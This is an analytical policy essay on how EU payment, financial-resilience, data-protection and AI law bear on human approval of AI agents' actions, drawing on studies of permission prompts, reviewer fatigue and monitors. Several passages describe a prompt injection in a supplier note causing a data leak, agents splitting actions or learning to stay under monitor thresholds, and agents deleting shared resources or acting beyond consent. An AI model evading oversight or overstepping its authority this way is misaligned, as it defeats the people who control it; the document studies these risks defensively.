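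For online payments, her approval must also be specific to one amount and one payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how this "dynamic linking" works. The bank shows her the amount and the payee, and her authentication generates a code for that payment. The bank accepts the code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee invalidates it. If she approves €60 for shoes from one shop and her agent then finds them cheaper at another, the agent needs her approval again.

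The bank must also protect the information on her screen from tampering, so she doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Relying on that account is a weakness of many approval prompts.

One approval can cover several payments if their total and all the payees are fixed. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for the sector, adds that the payer must be able to check the list of payees. For example, a shopping agent could fill baskets at five shops and ask its user to approve a total of €140 for all five.

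None of these rules exempts AI agents. The law firm Ashurst advises that strong authentication is necessary when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone, unless a general exemption applies. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, likewise finds no special EU rules for such payments.

### Payments that can skip authentication

The European Commission's standards allow, but don't require, a bank to skip authentication for some payments. The simplest exemption covers online payments of up to €30. It applies only if the customer's earlier online payments since she last authenticated total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The bank can choose which of these two limits to use.

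Banks can skip authentication for payments up to a limit, which is higher for banks with lower fraud rates. A bank's fraud rate for a given type of online payment is the value of its fraudulent payments divided by the value of all its payments of that type over 90 days.

| Largest payment without authentication | Most fraud allowed per €1 million of card payments | Most fraud allowed per €1 million of credit transfers |
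|---|---|---|
| €100 | €1,300 (0.13%) | €150 (0.015%) |
| €250 | €600 (0.06%) | €100 (0.01%) |
| €500 | €100 (0.01%) | €50 (0.005%) |

A bank whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for a ceiling in two consecutive quarters must stop using that ceiling until the rate is back within the limit. This rule is hard on small banks. If customers send €40 million in online transfers over 90 days, the €500 ceiling allows €2,000 of fraud, so one successful €3,000 scam puts the bank over the limit.

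To use the exemption, the bank must have a low fraud rate and also score the risk of each payment in real time. The exemption doesn't apply if the bank detects, for example, abnormal spending or unusual information about the device or software. An agent that runs in a distant data centre may look unusual in this way, so its user could get more requests for approval than if she shopped herself.

Two exemptions depend on the payee. The customer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then let payments of any amount to that payee through without authentication. She can also set up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. She must authenticate when she sets up the list or the series, and again if she changes either.

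Another exemption covers companies that pay through dedicated processes that consumers can't use. It has no maximum amount, but the national authority must be satisfied that the process is at least as secure as PSD2 requires.

### €480 to a new payee

Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent, in the banking app, to pay a plumber €480 (E). The amount is too large for the low-value exemption, and the plumber is not on her trusted list. The bank may skip authentication only if it qualifies for the €500 ceiling and its software finds nothing suspicious. Otherwise she must authenticate, and she sees the amount and the plumber's name before the money leaves.

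The customer approves the payment here. A bank clerk can check it too, but the clerk's approval can't replace hers. If the agent misreads a complaint and sends a payment nobody asked for, she hasn't authorised it. PSD2 then generally requires the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day after it learns of the mistake.

PSD2 and its standards *require* a form of action-tiered approval for this payment, because they make prior approval depend on the amount, the payee and the risk of fraud. Approval has to come first because a customer usually can't revoke a payment order once her bank has received it.

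The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank reported that strong authentication had helped reduce payment fraud but that criminals were adapting. Strong authentication verifies that the right person agreed to a particular payment, but it doesn't detect whether the invoice being paid is forged.

### A €25 purchase, and a large payment in pieces

If a consumer's shopping agent buys a €25 book with her card, the low-value exemption normally applies. Her bank decides whether to use the exemption, so if she wants to approve every purchase, she has to set that rule in the agent.

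The exemption stops applying if the agent keeps buying. Both limits count only earlier payments, so, read literally, the sixth €25 purchase in a row would need authentication under the €100 limit, and the seventh under the five-payment limit. Purchases over €30 need another exemption from the start. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Meta has said purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200. Muse's users are largely American, but European shoppers with similar habits would rarely stay under €30.

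The cumulative limits also discourage splitting a payment. If a fraudster tricks the agent into sending €480 as sixteen payments of €30, the €100 limit means the customer has to authenticate the fifth, tenth and fifteenth. The fraudster therefore needs three approvals, where a single €480 payment would need one, and can take only €120 before the first. Without a cumulative limit, all sixteen payments would go through without the customer authenticating any of them.

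This protection has gaps. The fifth request shows a payment of €30 and does not have to show the €120 already paid, so the customer may approve it without suspicion. The count also restarts each time she authenticates, so if she often makes larger payments herself, a slow series of small ones might never reach the limit. Each bank counts only the payments it handles, so an agent with access to accounts at three banks has three separate allowances.

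The standards set no cumulative limit on the exemptions for low-fraud banks and trusted payees. However, the bank's risk score must take the customer's past spending into account, which may catch a run of €90 payments.

### Whether a standing mandate can replace approval each time

People use shopping agents so that they do not have to deal with every purchase. A user might tell her agent to keep her printer in ink for no more than €40 a month, and consider any purchase within that budget approved.

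According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*, the EBA concluded in November 2025 that the AI Act created no immediate need for new or revised EBA guidelines. That conclusion doesn't settle whether a budget can count as approval. *Agentic Payments* (2026), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, expects people to limit their agents through spending caps and permitted means of payment, and compares this to a direct debit mandate. But a direct debit mandate names the business that may collect the money, whereas the printer budget lets the agent choose any shop.

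That difference is decisive under the Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace most of PSD2. The April 2026 compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) exempts payments that the payee initiates from authentication, to the extent that the payer has no "interaction or involvement". If the customer sets up the mandate online and her payment provider takes part, she must authenticate then, but not for each later payment.

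In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Matt Berryman, who works in payment authentication, argues that an agent's purchase cannot use this route. A customer who tells an agent to buy something triggers the payment herself. The payer must also give the mandate to the payee, but she has given hers to the agent. Merchants can label such a purchase in their messages to her bank, but the label is only their own description of it. *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Grabowski and Costea, 2026) also distinguishes agents' payments from merchant-initiated ones.

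So the customer could authorise one ink shop to charge her whenever the printer runs low, and authenticate once. If her agent chooses the cheapest shop each month, every purchase needs authentication or an exemption. The agent faces the stricter rule even though it works for her, but the shop is a known business with which she has an agreement. For repeated credit transfers at a payee's request, the compromise text requires the agreement to set out their frequency, their amounts and when the amounts may vary. The text also gives her refund rights, so she has a remedy afterwards in place of approval beforehand. An agent with a firm €40 cap might still expose her to less risk than a shop that can vary its charges, but the text has no equivalent exemption for such a cap.

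The compromise text requires strong authentication before a customer raises her spending limits online, so an agent can't spend more simply by raising the limit first. PSD2's general clause on risky remote actions could already cover this, but the new wording makes the requirement explicit.

The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, and that the European Parliament had yet to vote. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, the consultants Sartor and Orban (2026) expected firms to have to comply from the first half of 2028. Under the compromise text, the EBA must draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force, and these would set the exemptions and their euro amounts. The standards could change the €30 limit. They could also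 create an exemption for capped agents, if the EBA can base it on the permitted criteria, which include fraud risk, amount and recurrence.

### Changes to a financial firm's systems

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 9(4)(e), a firm must have documented procedures and controls to ensure that it records, tests, assesses, approves, implements and verifies every change to its computer systems, including software, hardware and security settings. The rule applies whether or not a change involves personal data, a decision about an individual or a use the AI Act lists as high-risk.

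Article 17 of the technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, requires the firm to document the purpose and expected result of a change, check its effect on security, and plan how to abandon or reverse it if it fails. The function that approves a change must be independent of those that request and implement it.

Suppose the bank's agent finds a rounding error in the payment system and writes a two-line correction (G). It can write and test the code in a separate environment. Before the code goes live, someone independent has to approve it, and the bank needs a plan for reversing it and handling any payments that fail in the meantime.

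The independence requirement rules out a common way of using agents, in which a developer asks an agent for a correction and is then prompted to approve its deployment. The developer who requested the change should not approve it, so the bank has to send the prompt to someone else or block deployment until another team agrees.

DORA sets no thresholds like those for payments. The procedures must be based on a risk assessment, so the bank can review a new payment feature at length and a corrected spelling mistake in seconds. But the article covers *all* changes, so letting an agent deploy small changes that nobody has approved in any form would conflict with it. The bank could try to approve a narrow class of routine changes in advance. It is unclear from the text whether that counts as approving each one, but the approach is easier to defend if software checks that each change belongs to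 the class.

In an emergency, the firm can approve a change after it is made. If a bank's payment system fails overnight, an agent could install a fix under the bank's emergency procedure, and staff would assess and approve it later. The standards require safeguards for such changes but set no deadline for the later approval. If a bank called every change urgent, the requirement for prior approval would have no effect.

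Deleting the production table (F) is very probably a change too, because removing a whole table alters the structure of the database, and software that uses it may stop working. Deleting a few outdated rows is harder to classify, because systems do that routinely. DORA also requires firms to keep backups and to limit access to what approved tasks require, so the bank may have to revoke the agent's permission to delete tables.

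The agent is itself one of the bank's systems. The bank's procedures must therefore cover changes to it, such as when the software company replaces its language model or an administrator gives it access to another database. As with the payment rule on spending limits, somebody must approve an increase in what the agent can do.

DORA doesn't apply to firms outside the financial sector, so it would not require an online shop to approve its own agent's changes.

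### Whether the approver must be human

PSD2 requires the payer to authenticate, and a payer may be a company. When the payer is a consumer, the method of authentication makes it likely, but not certain, that a person is involved. An agent has no fingerprint, but it could store a password and perhaps read a code sent to a phone. The European Commission's standards require banks to ensure that only the customer is associated with her security credentials, and PSD2 requires her to take reasonable steps to keep them safe. A customer who gives all of them to an agent defeats the purpose of the check and may bear some of the loss if money disappears.

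Payment law may not require a person to approve a company's payments. Under the exemption for secure corporate processes, an agent could pay suppliers' invoices of any size without anyone seeing the individual payments. The national authority has to be satisfied with the process, which is closer to approving a system than an action. A company that wants a person to check invoices above €10,000 has to make that rule itself.

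DORA requires the firm's management to approve the procedure for making changes, but doesn't specify who must approve each change. Other EU laws, such as the Platform Work Directive, explicitly require "a human being". DORA's omission suggests that software may approve some changes, for instance after they pass a fixed set of tests that people chose. However, the standards refer to independent functions with defined responsibilities, which most naturally means teams of people.

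Automatic approval under rules set by a responsible team seems defensible for correcting the spelling mistake. But the bank would take a considerable risk if it let a second AI agent approve a change the first had written to the payment system. Two agents built on the same model may miss the same errors, and the bank would have to persuade its supervisor that the second agent was independent of the first.

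## Where action-based triggers fail: steps that add up, split actions and too many prompts

Payments suit an action-based trigger because each one has an amount, a payee and a moment when the money leaves. Much of the harm an agent can do has no such moment. It may build up over several steps, stay just under a threshold, or depend on facts the rule doesn't cover. Even when the rule applies, it protects people only if the person who receives the prompt examines it.

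### A confidential file, then an ordinary e-mail

Suppose the bank requires approval whenever its agent e-mails a customer's file to an outsider. A loan officer asks about a customer, and the agent opens her loan file. Reading the file changes nothing outside the agent, so it needs no approval. Later, the agent e-mails the bank's software supplier about a rounding error and copies the customer's income and debts into the message to illustrate it. The supplier is an approved contact and the e-mail has no attachment, so the rule doesn't apply, and the customer's data leaves the bank without approval.

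Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations organisations worry about often lie in sequences like this one and can't be found by inspecting either step alone. They want software to check each step before it happens, using four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it is about to do, and what the organisation's other agents have done. Each rule uses these inputs to calculate the probability that the step would break it. An ordinary permission, such as "this agent may send e-mail", is a special case that ignores the agent's history.

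One of their example rules covers data leaving the organisation. The score is the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has touched during the task, divided by the maximum possible rating. If the bank rates data from 0 to 4 and gives loan files a 3, the e-mail to the supplier scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A bank that required approval above 0.5 would hold the e-mail until a member of staff approved it. If the agent had read only the branch opening hours, rated 0, the same e-mail would score 0 and go out without approval.

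When several rules apply to one step, the software calculates the probability that the step breaks at least one of them. For example, scores of 0.75 and 0.2 give 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. This method can block harmless work, because ten rules that each score 0.1 give about 0.65. The scores aren't true probabilities until someone has compared them with real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues call this comparison the central open problem. Their paper contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops this kind of software.

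Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send that report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right. In 80 scripted cases where the violation lay in the sequence of steps, the monitor caught 69 with its record and 16 without it.

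When a trigger takes an agent's earlier steps into account, harmless actions can score high too. Once the bank's agent has opened one loan file, every later e-mail to an outsider scores 0.75, even a reply about a printer repair. To avoid this, the bank could start each job in a new session with an empty memory. It could also trace which data went into each document, as the monitor in the invoice test does, though that monitor assumes that a new document inherits the sensitivity of everything the agent used to make it.

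An action-based trigger can take earlier steps into account, so the path objection defeats only rules that describe an act in isolation. The e-mail would still be the act submitted for approval, but whether it needs approval would depend on the steps that led to it. Article 14(5) of the AI Act already works this way, since it covers any action that relies on an unconfirmed biometric match. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to record the steps of every agent involved, because one agent may read the confidential file and another send the message. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system when classifying them, and a rule that considers earlier steps would need a similar approach.

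### Splitting and renaming

Suppose the bank requires approval before its agent deletes more than 1,000 records at once. An agent that clears 5,000 old records in batches of 500 never reaches the threshold. This can happen unintentionally, because software often works in batches to avoid overloading a database. But a firm that finds approvals a nuisance has a reason to prefer small batches.

The obvious remedy is to count the total, as the cumulative limits on unauthenticated payments do. Someone must then decide whether to count per task, per day or per agent. Counting works well for money and fairly well for deleted records, but badly for information, since five e-mails may each reveal one harmless fact about a customer and together identify her. Rules on disclosure therefore need a record of what the agent has already revealed.

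An agent might also learn to stay below a threshold. With a long memory and access to its own scores, it could find steps that each score low but together produce a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems. In March 2026 they thought it reasonable to assume that agents did not plan this way, but called the assumption fragile. Nannini and colleagues were already warning that language models may learn to evade oversight, so a legislature would be unwise to rely on that assumption.

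Renaming an act can have the same effect as splitting it. A labour platform might call a suspension a pause in offers, and a lender might leave an application "incomplete" for months without refusing it. Legislators have anticipated some of this. California's insurance law covers delaying care as well as denying it, and the Platform Work Directive covers any decision as harmful to the worker as a suspension.

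The best answer to renaming is to judge an action by its effect on the person instead of its name, although this makes the law somewhat less certain. A legislature can limit that uncertainty by keeping the named act as the main rule and using the effect test as a backstop, since the main rule would then settle most cases.

A label can also be wrong when nobody is trying to evade a rule. To enforce a rule such as "never delete", software has to identify which of an agent's tools can delete things. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that does this from each tool's name and description. In simulated bans on each category of action, the classifier let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to serve as a security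 barrier by itself.

### Who grades the actions

Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public website may be a serious leak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a similar example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which now checks the destination before such an upload.

An ordinary command may be dangerous because of a fact that the command doesn't show and the agent has misunderstood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. Agents have also mistaken a shared resource for one that existed only for testing.

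A command's effects may also not be apparent from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The command can't be graded reliably without reading the script.

Reviewers may grade the same action differently even when they have the same information. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers sort 125 actions by a coding agent into safe, needs approval or block. The number of actions each reviewer labelled safe ranged from 45 to 87. Their overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the reviewers were AI models that Turan had instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict, and these instructions caused some of the disagreement. Turan also chose many of the actions because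 they were hard to classify. Real staff grading ordinary actions might agree more often.

A scheme can work without grading every action perfectly. In the version Anthropic describes, Claude Code freely reads and searches files, and it freely edits those within the user's project because the programmer can restore an earlier version. A second AI model checks almost every other action, based on what the action would really do and whether the user asked for it. Of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the user as having consented.

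Those misses suggest that software can grade an action's stakes and reversibility more easily than it can tell whether someone authorised it. They also show why a legislature should name only acts whose danger varies little with context. Closing a worker's account is a good candidate, but deleting a database table (F) is not, because the same command may remove a live table or a test table that a programmer created five minutes ago.

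### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Even a well-drafted trigger leaves the oversight to a person. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved the plan.

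Legislators did not follow this approach. The EU adopted the AI Act two years later with human oversight among its main requirements, although Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system. AESIA's suggestion to test reviewers with deliberate errors is closer to what Green asked for, because it would produce evidence about the people who do the job.

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has since run a large experiment on the question. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI advice, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that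 ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They had favoured women without advice, but discriminated against them when advised by the discriminatory AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but not the bias by nationality. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overruled it partly to suit their own preferences.

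This matters for the bank's ranking (B) and loan refusals (C), because counting how often staff depart from the agent's advice would have made this oversight look effective. The experiment may understate what overseers can do, since it paid participants for how well their chosen applicants performed, not for fairness. In follow-up interviews, though, professionals also put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and calls for clear guidance on when to override an AI and continuous monitoring of the results.

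People may follow an AI more closely in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the simulated AI recommendations. The two studies differ on how readily people follow software, but in both, the software's bias affected the final decisions.

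### When almost every answer is yes

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to receive these prompts in large numbers. Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026 it reported a figure of 97% and said that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a task. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they notice danger.

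Anthropic ran a deliberate-error test, of the kind AESIA suggests, on 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in an environment made for the study. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results, and the testers were not risking projects of their own.

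The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. For commands like these, a law that simply required a human click in addition to the classifier would have added very little safety.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands.

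Reviewers of real software show a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, through 11,429 reviews in seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but the data do not directly measure its quality.

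Reviewers can also miss defects when they make an effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely, so an employer can't rely on a reviewer's own sense of having checked properly.

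Weak approval also appears in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. The sample contains only incidents, so it can't show how often approval prevented one.

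### Fewer prompts, or better ones

If reviewers tire, a system that asks them less often might be safer. Turan modelled this with an imaginary reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

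In August 2026, Yan compared three permission systems by having 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the system decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time spent |
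|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model allowed clear cases and asked the user about the rest | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user set standing rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The AI model removed eight prompts about harmless actions and kept all seven about unrequested ones, so this arrangement comes closest to fewer, better-placed approvals. Its users blocked slightly less than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan did not test this difference, which may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that removing the eight prompts made people more careful.

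The users with standing rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The three systems differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of prompting users less often. Sessions also lasted only about eleven minutes, too short to show whether fewer prompts help after weeks of work.

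The prompt's content seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to make twelve decisions each, half of them about forbidden actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
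| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gap between the log and the consequence screen could be chance, since the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer wrongful approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers wrongly approved 7 out of 30 with either screen, so a better screen only partly answers the path objection. The volunteers also saw a forbidden action half the time, whereas a bank clerk might see one a month and stop expecting it.

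These results suggest a different reason for asking less often. A useful prompt takes about twice as long to answer as a bare one, so it is practical only if prompts are rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the bank's agent made 1,000 calls a day with the same share of irreversible ones, approving every call on a bare screen would take about four and a half hours. Approving only the eight irreversible calls, on a screen that shows the consequence, would take under five minutes. The bank could then spend several minutes on each prompt and send it to someone who knows the subject.

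The timing of prompts within a task also affects how long it takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. Checks at calculated points during a task cut average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the calculation was designed to save time, so it won't necessarily place a check before an irreversible action.

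None of these experiments followed employees who receive a few prompts a week about real payments or live databases, with dangerous requests as rare as in practice. None compared approval by the person who started the agent with approval by an independent colleague, which DORA requires for changes to a bank's systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own testers performed badly. That advice is sensible if a specialist with time and a stake in the outcome does much better than a paid tester.

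## Which provisions have room for approval by action, and how it could be written into them

A bank that puts its agent under action-tiered approval has to satisfy several EU laws, which do not treat all actions alike. The table below assumes that the software company sold the agent for recruitment, lending and office work, which makes it high-risk. In the last two rows, the deletion and the code change happen at an online furniture shop instead of the bank. The shop's agent only maintains the shop's computers, so it is not high-risk, and the database table it deletes lists delivery zones.

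| Action | AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | GDPR, Article 22 (now) | GDPR, Articles 24, 25, 32 and 35 (now) | Financial rules (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Complaint summary | Accommodates | Silent | Accommodates | Silent |
| B. Ranking of job applicants | Accommodates | Conflicts if the list alone rejects people and no exception applies | Accommodates | Silent |
| C. Loan refusal | Accommodates | Conflicts with unreviewed refusals unless an exception applies | Accommodates | Silent |
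| D. Customer's file e-mailed to an accountant | Accommodates | Silent | Accommodates | Silent |
| E. €480 to a new payee | Probably accommodates | Silent | Accommodates | Requires (PSD2) |
| F. Production table deleted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Accommodates if someone approves it, conflicts if nobody does (DORA) |
| G. Code change to the payment system | Probably accommodates | Silent | Accommodates | Accommodates if someone approves it, conflicts if nobody does (DORA) |
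| F at the furniture shop | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| G at the furniture shop | Silent | Silent | Accommodates if the software handles personal data | Silent |

Only payment law requires approval that depends on the stakes. DORA requires approval for every change to a bank's systems, however small, so it conflicts with a tier in which the agent makes changes without approval.

Letting the agent issue clear-cut loan refusals by itself may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but it breaches Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applies. A compliance officer who worked only from the AI Act could miss this conflict, so it is safer to read along each row and follow the strictest requirement.

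Article 14 applies to the agent but doesn't cover the deletion of the table, because losing a list of exchange rates doesn't by itself threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. It is less clear whether the article covers the payment and the code change. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, but it isn't settled whether an ordinary financial loss counts as a risk under Article 14.

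### The furniture shop

If the shop's agent deletes the delivery zones, the shop can't promise anyone a delivery date until somebody restores them. None of the provisions in the table bears on whether a person should have approved the deletion. They cover the code change slightly better. A new checkout page handles customers' names and addresses, so the GDPR's security duty applies, and an approval step would help the shop show that it had taken care. Even that duty would not apply if the agent changed the software that assigns sofas to warehouse shelves.

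Nannini and colleagues list the laws that apply to each common kind of agent. For an agent that writes and deploys code, they name the AI Act's transparency rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act if the code ends up in a product with digital elements. The transparency rules require telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products on sale. Neither governs who approves a change to a shop's own server. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity might support an approval step in sectors such as energy or cloud computing, but it does not generally cover furniture shops.

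### A standard for human oversight

The EU has several ways to add rules on approval without passing a new statute. The most advanced is a harmonised standard, a technical document that explains how to meet a legal requirement. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the European Commission noted when it requested the standards. A provider that followed an oversight standard would not have to devise its own proof that people can oversee its agent effectively.

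CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins. One standard, on quality management (how a provider organises its work), has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in support of the Act. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect for the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

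The standard on human oversight is further behind. It was originally planned to share one document, prEN 18229-1, with logging and transparency, and AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) still described it that way in December 2025. The drafters have since split the document into three parts. The first now covers only logging, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The second covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the third, prEN 18229-3, covers oversight. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft of the third part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

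The table of contents from DIN lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before an action has no category of its own, but it might fit under alerts if the agent raised the alert before acting and waited for an answer. The chapter on biometric identification comes closer to prior approval, because it includes technical means of preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". Headings are not requirements, and the text under any of them may require approval in some cases.

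Other headings suit approval by action. The draft begins with identifying risk scenarios and then selecting measures, so a provider could treat "the agent refuses a loan" and "the agent files a summary" as separate scenarios that need different oversight. The draft also has headings on the time available for a reaction and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as an e-mail that leaves the bank in a fraction of a second. A fourth category, for actions that wait until a person agrees, would be a natural addition.

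Anyone who asked for that addition during the consultation may have to wait for it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that some AI standards may skip the usual final vote if the consultation ends in their favour, with the drafters addressing comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. If the oversight standard is one of them, its first edition could look much like the August draft.

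Some critics expect little from the standards. The Future Society, a think tank, predicted that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues recount. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents, but two of those three authors work at the Future Society, so the two criticisms are not really independent. Any standard would also be optional, because a provider may show in another way that it complies with Article 14. And it would not cover the furniture shop's agent, which doesn't have to comply with Article 14.

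### What the Commission can do by itself

*Article 41* lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or done too little to address fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect that no reference to a suitable standard will be published in the Official Journal within a reasonable period.

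Common specifications create the same presumption as a standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Suppose a specification required an agent to hold any irreversible action that gravely threatens someone's rights until a person approves it. A provider that preferred a thirty-minute delay, during which staff could cancel the action, would have to show that the delay protected people at least as well.

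The Commission would struggle to meet the conditions for writing its own specification while the oversight draft is making progress. It would have a better case if the finished standard left out prior approval altogether. It could then decline to publish the standard's reference, on the ground that the standard did too little for fundamental rights, and write a specification instead. That specification would last only until the Commission accepted a standard on the same requirement.

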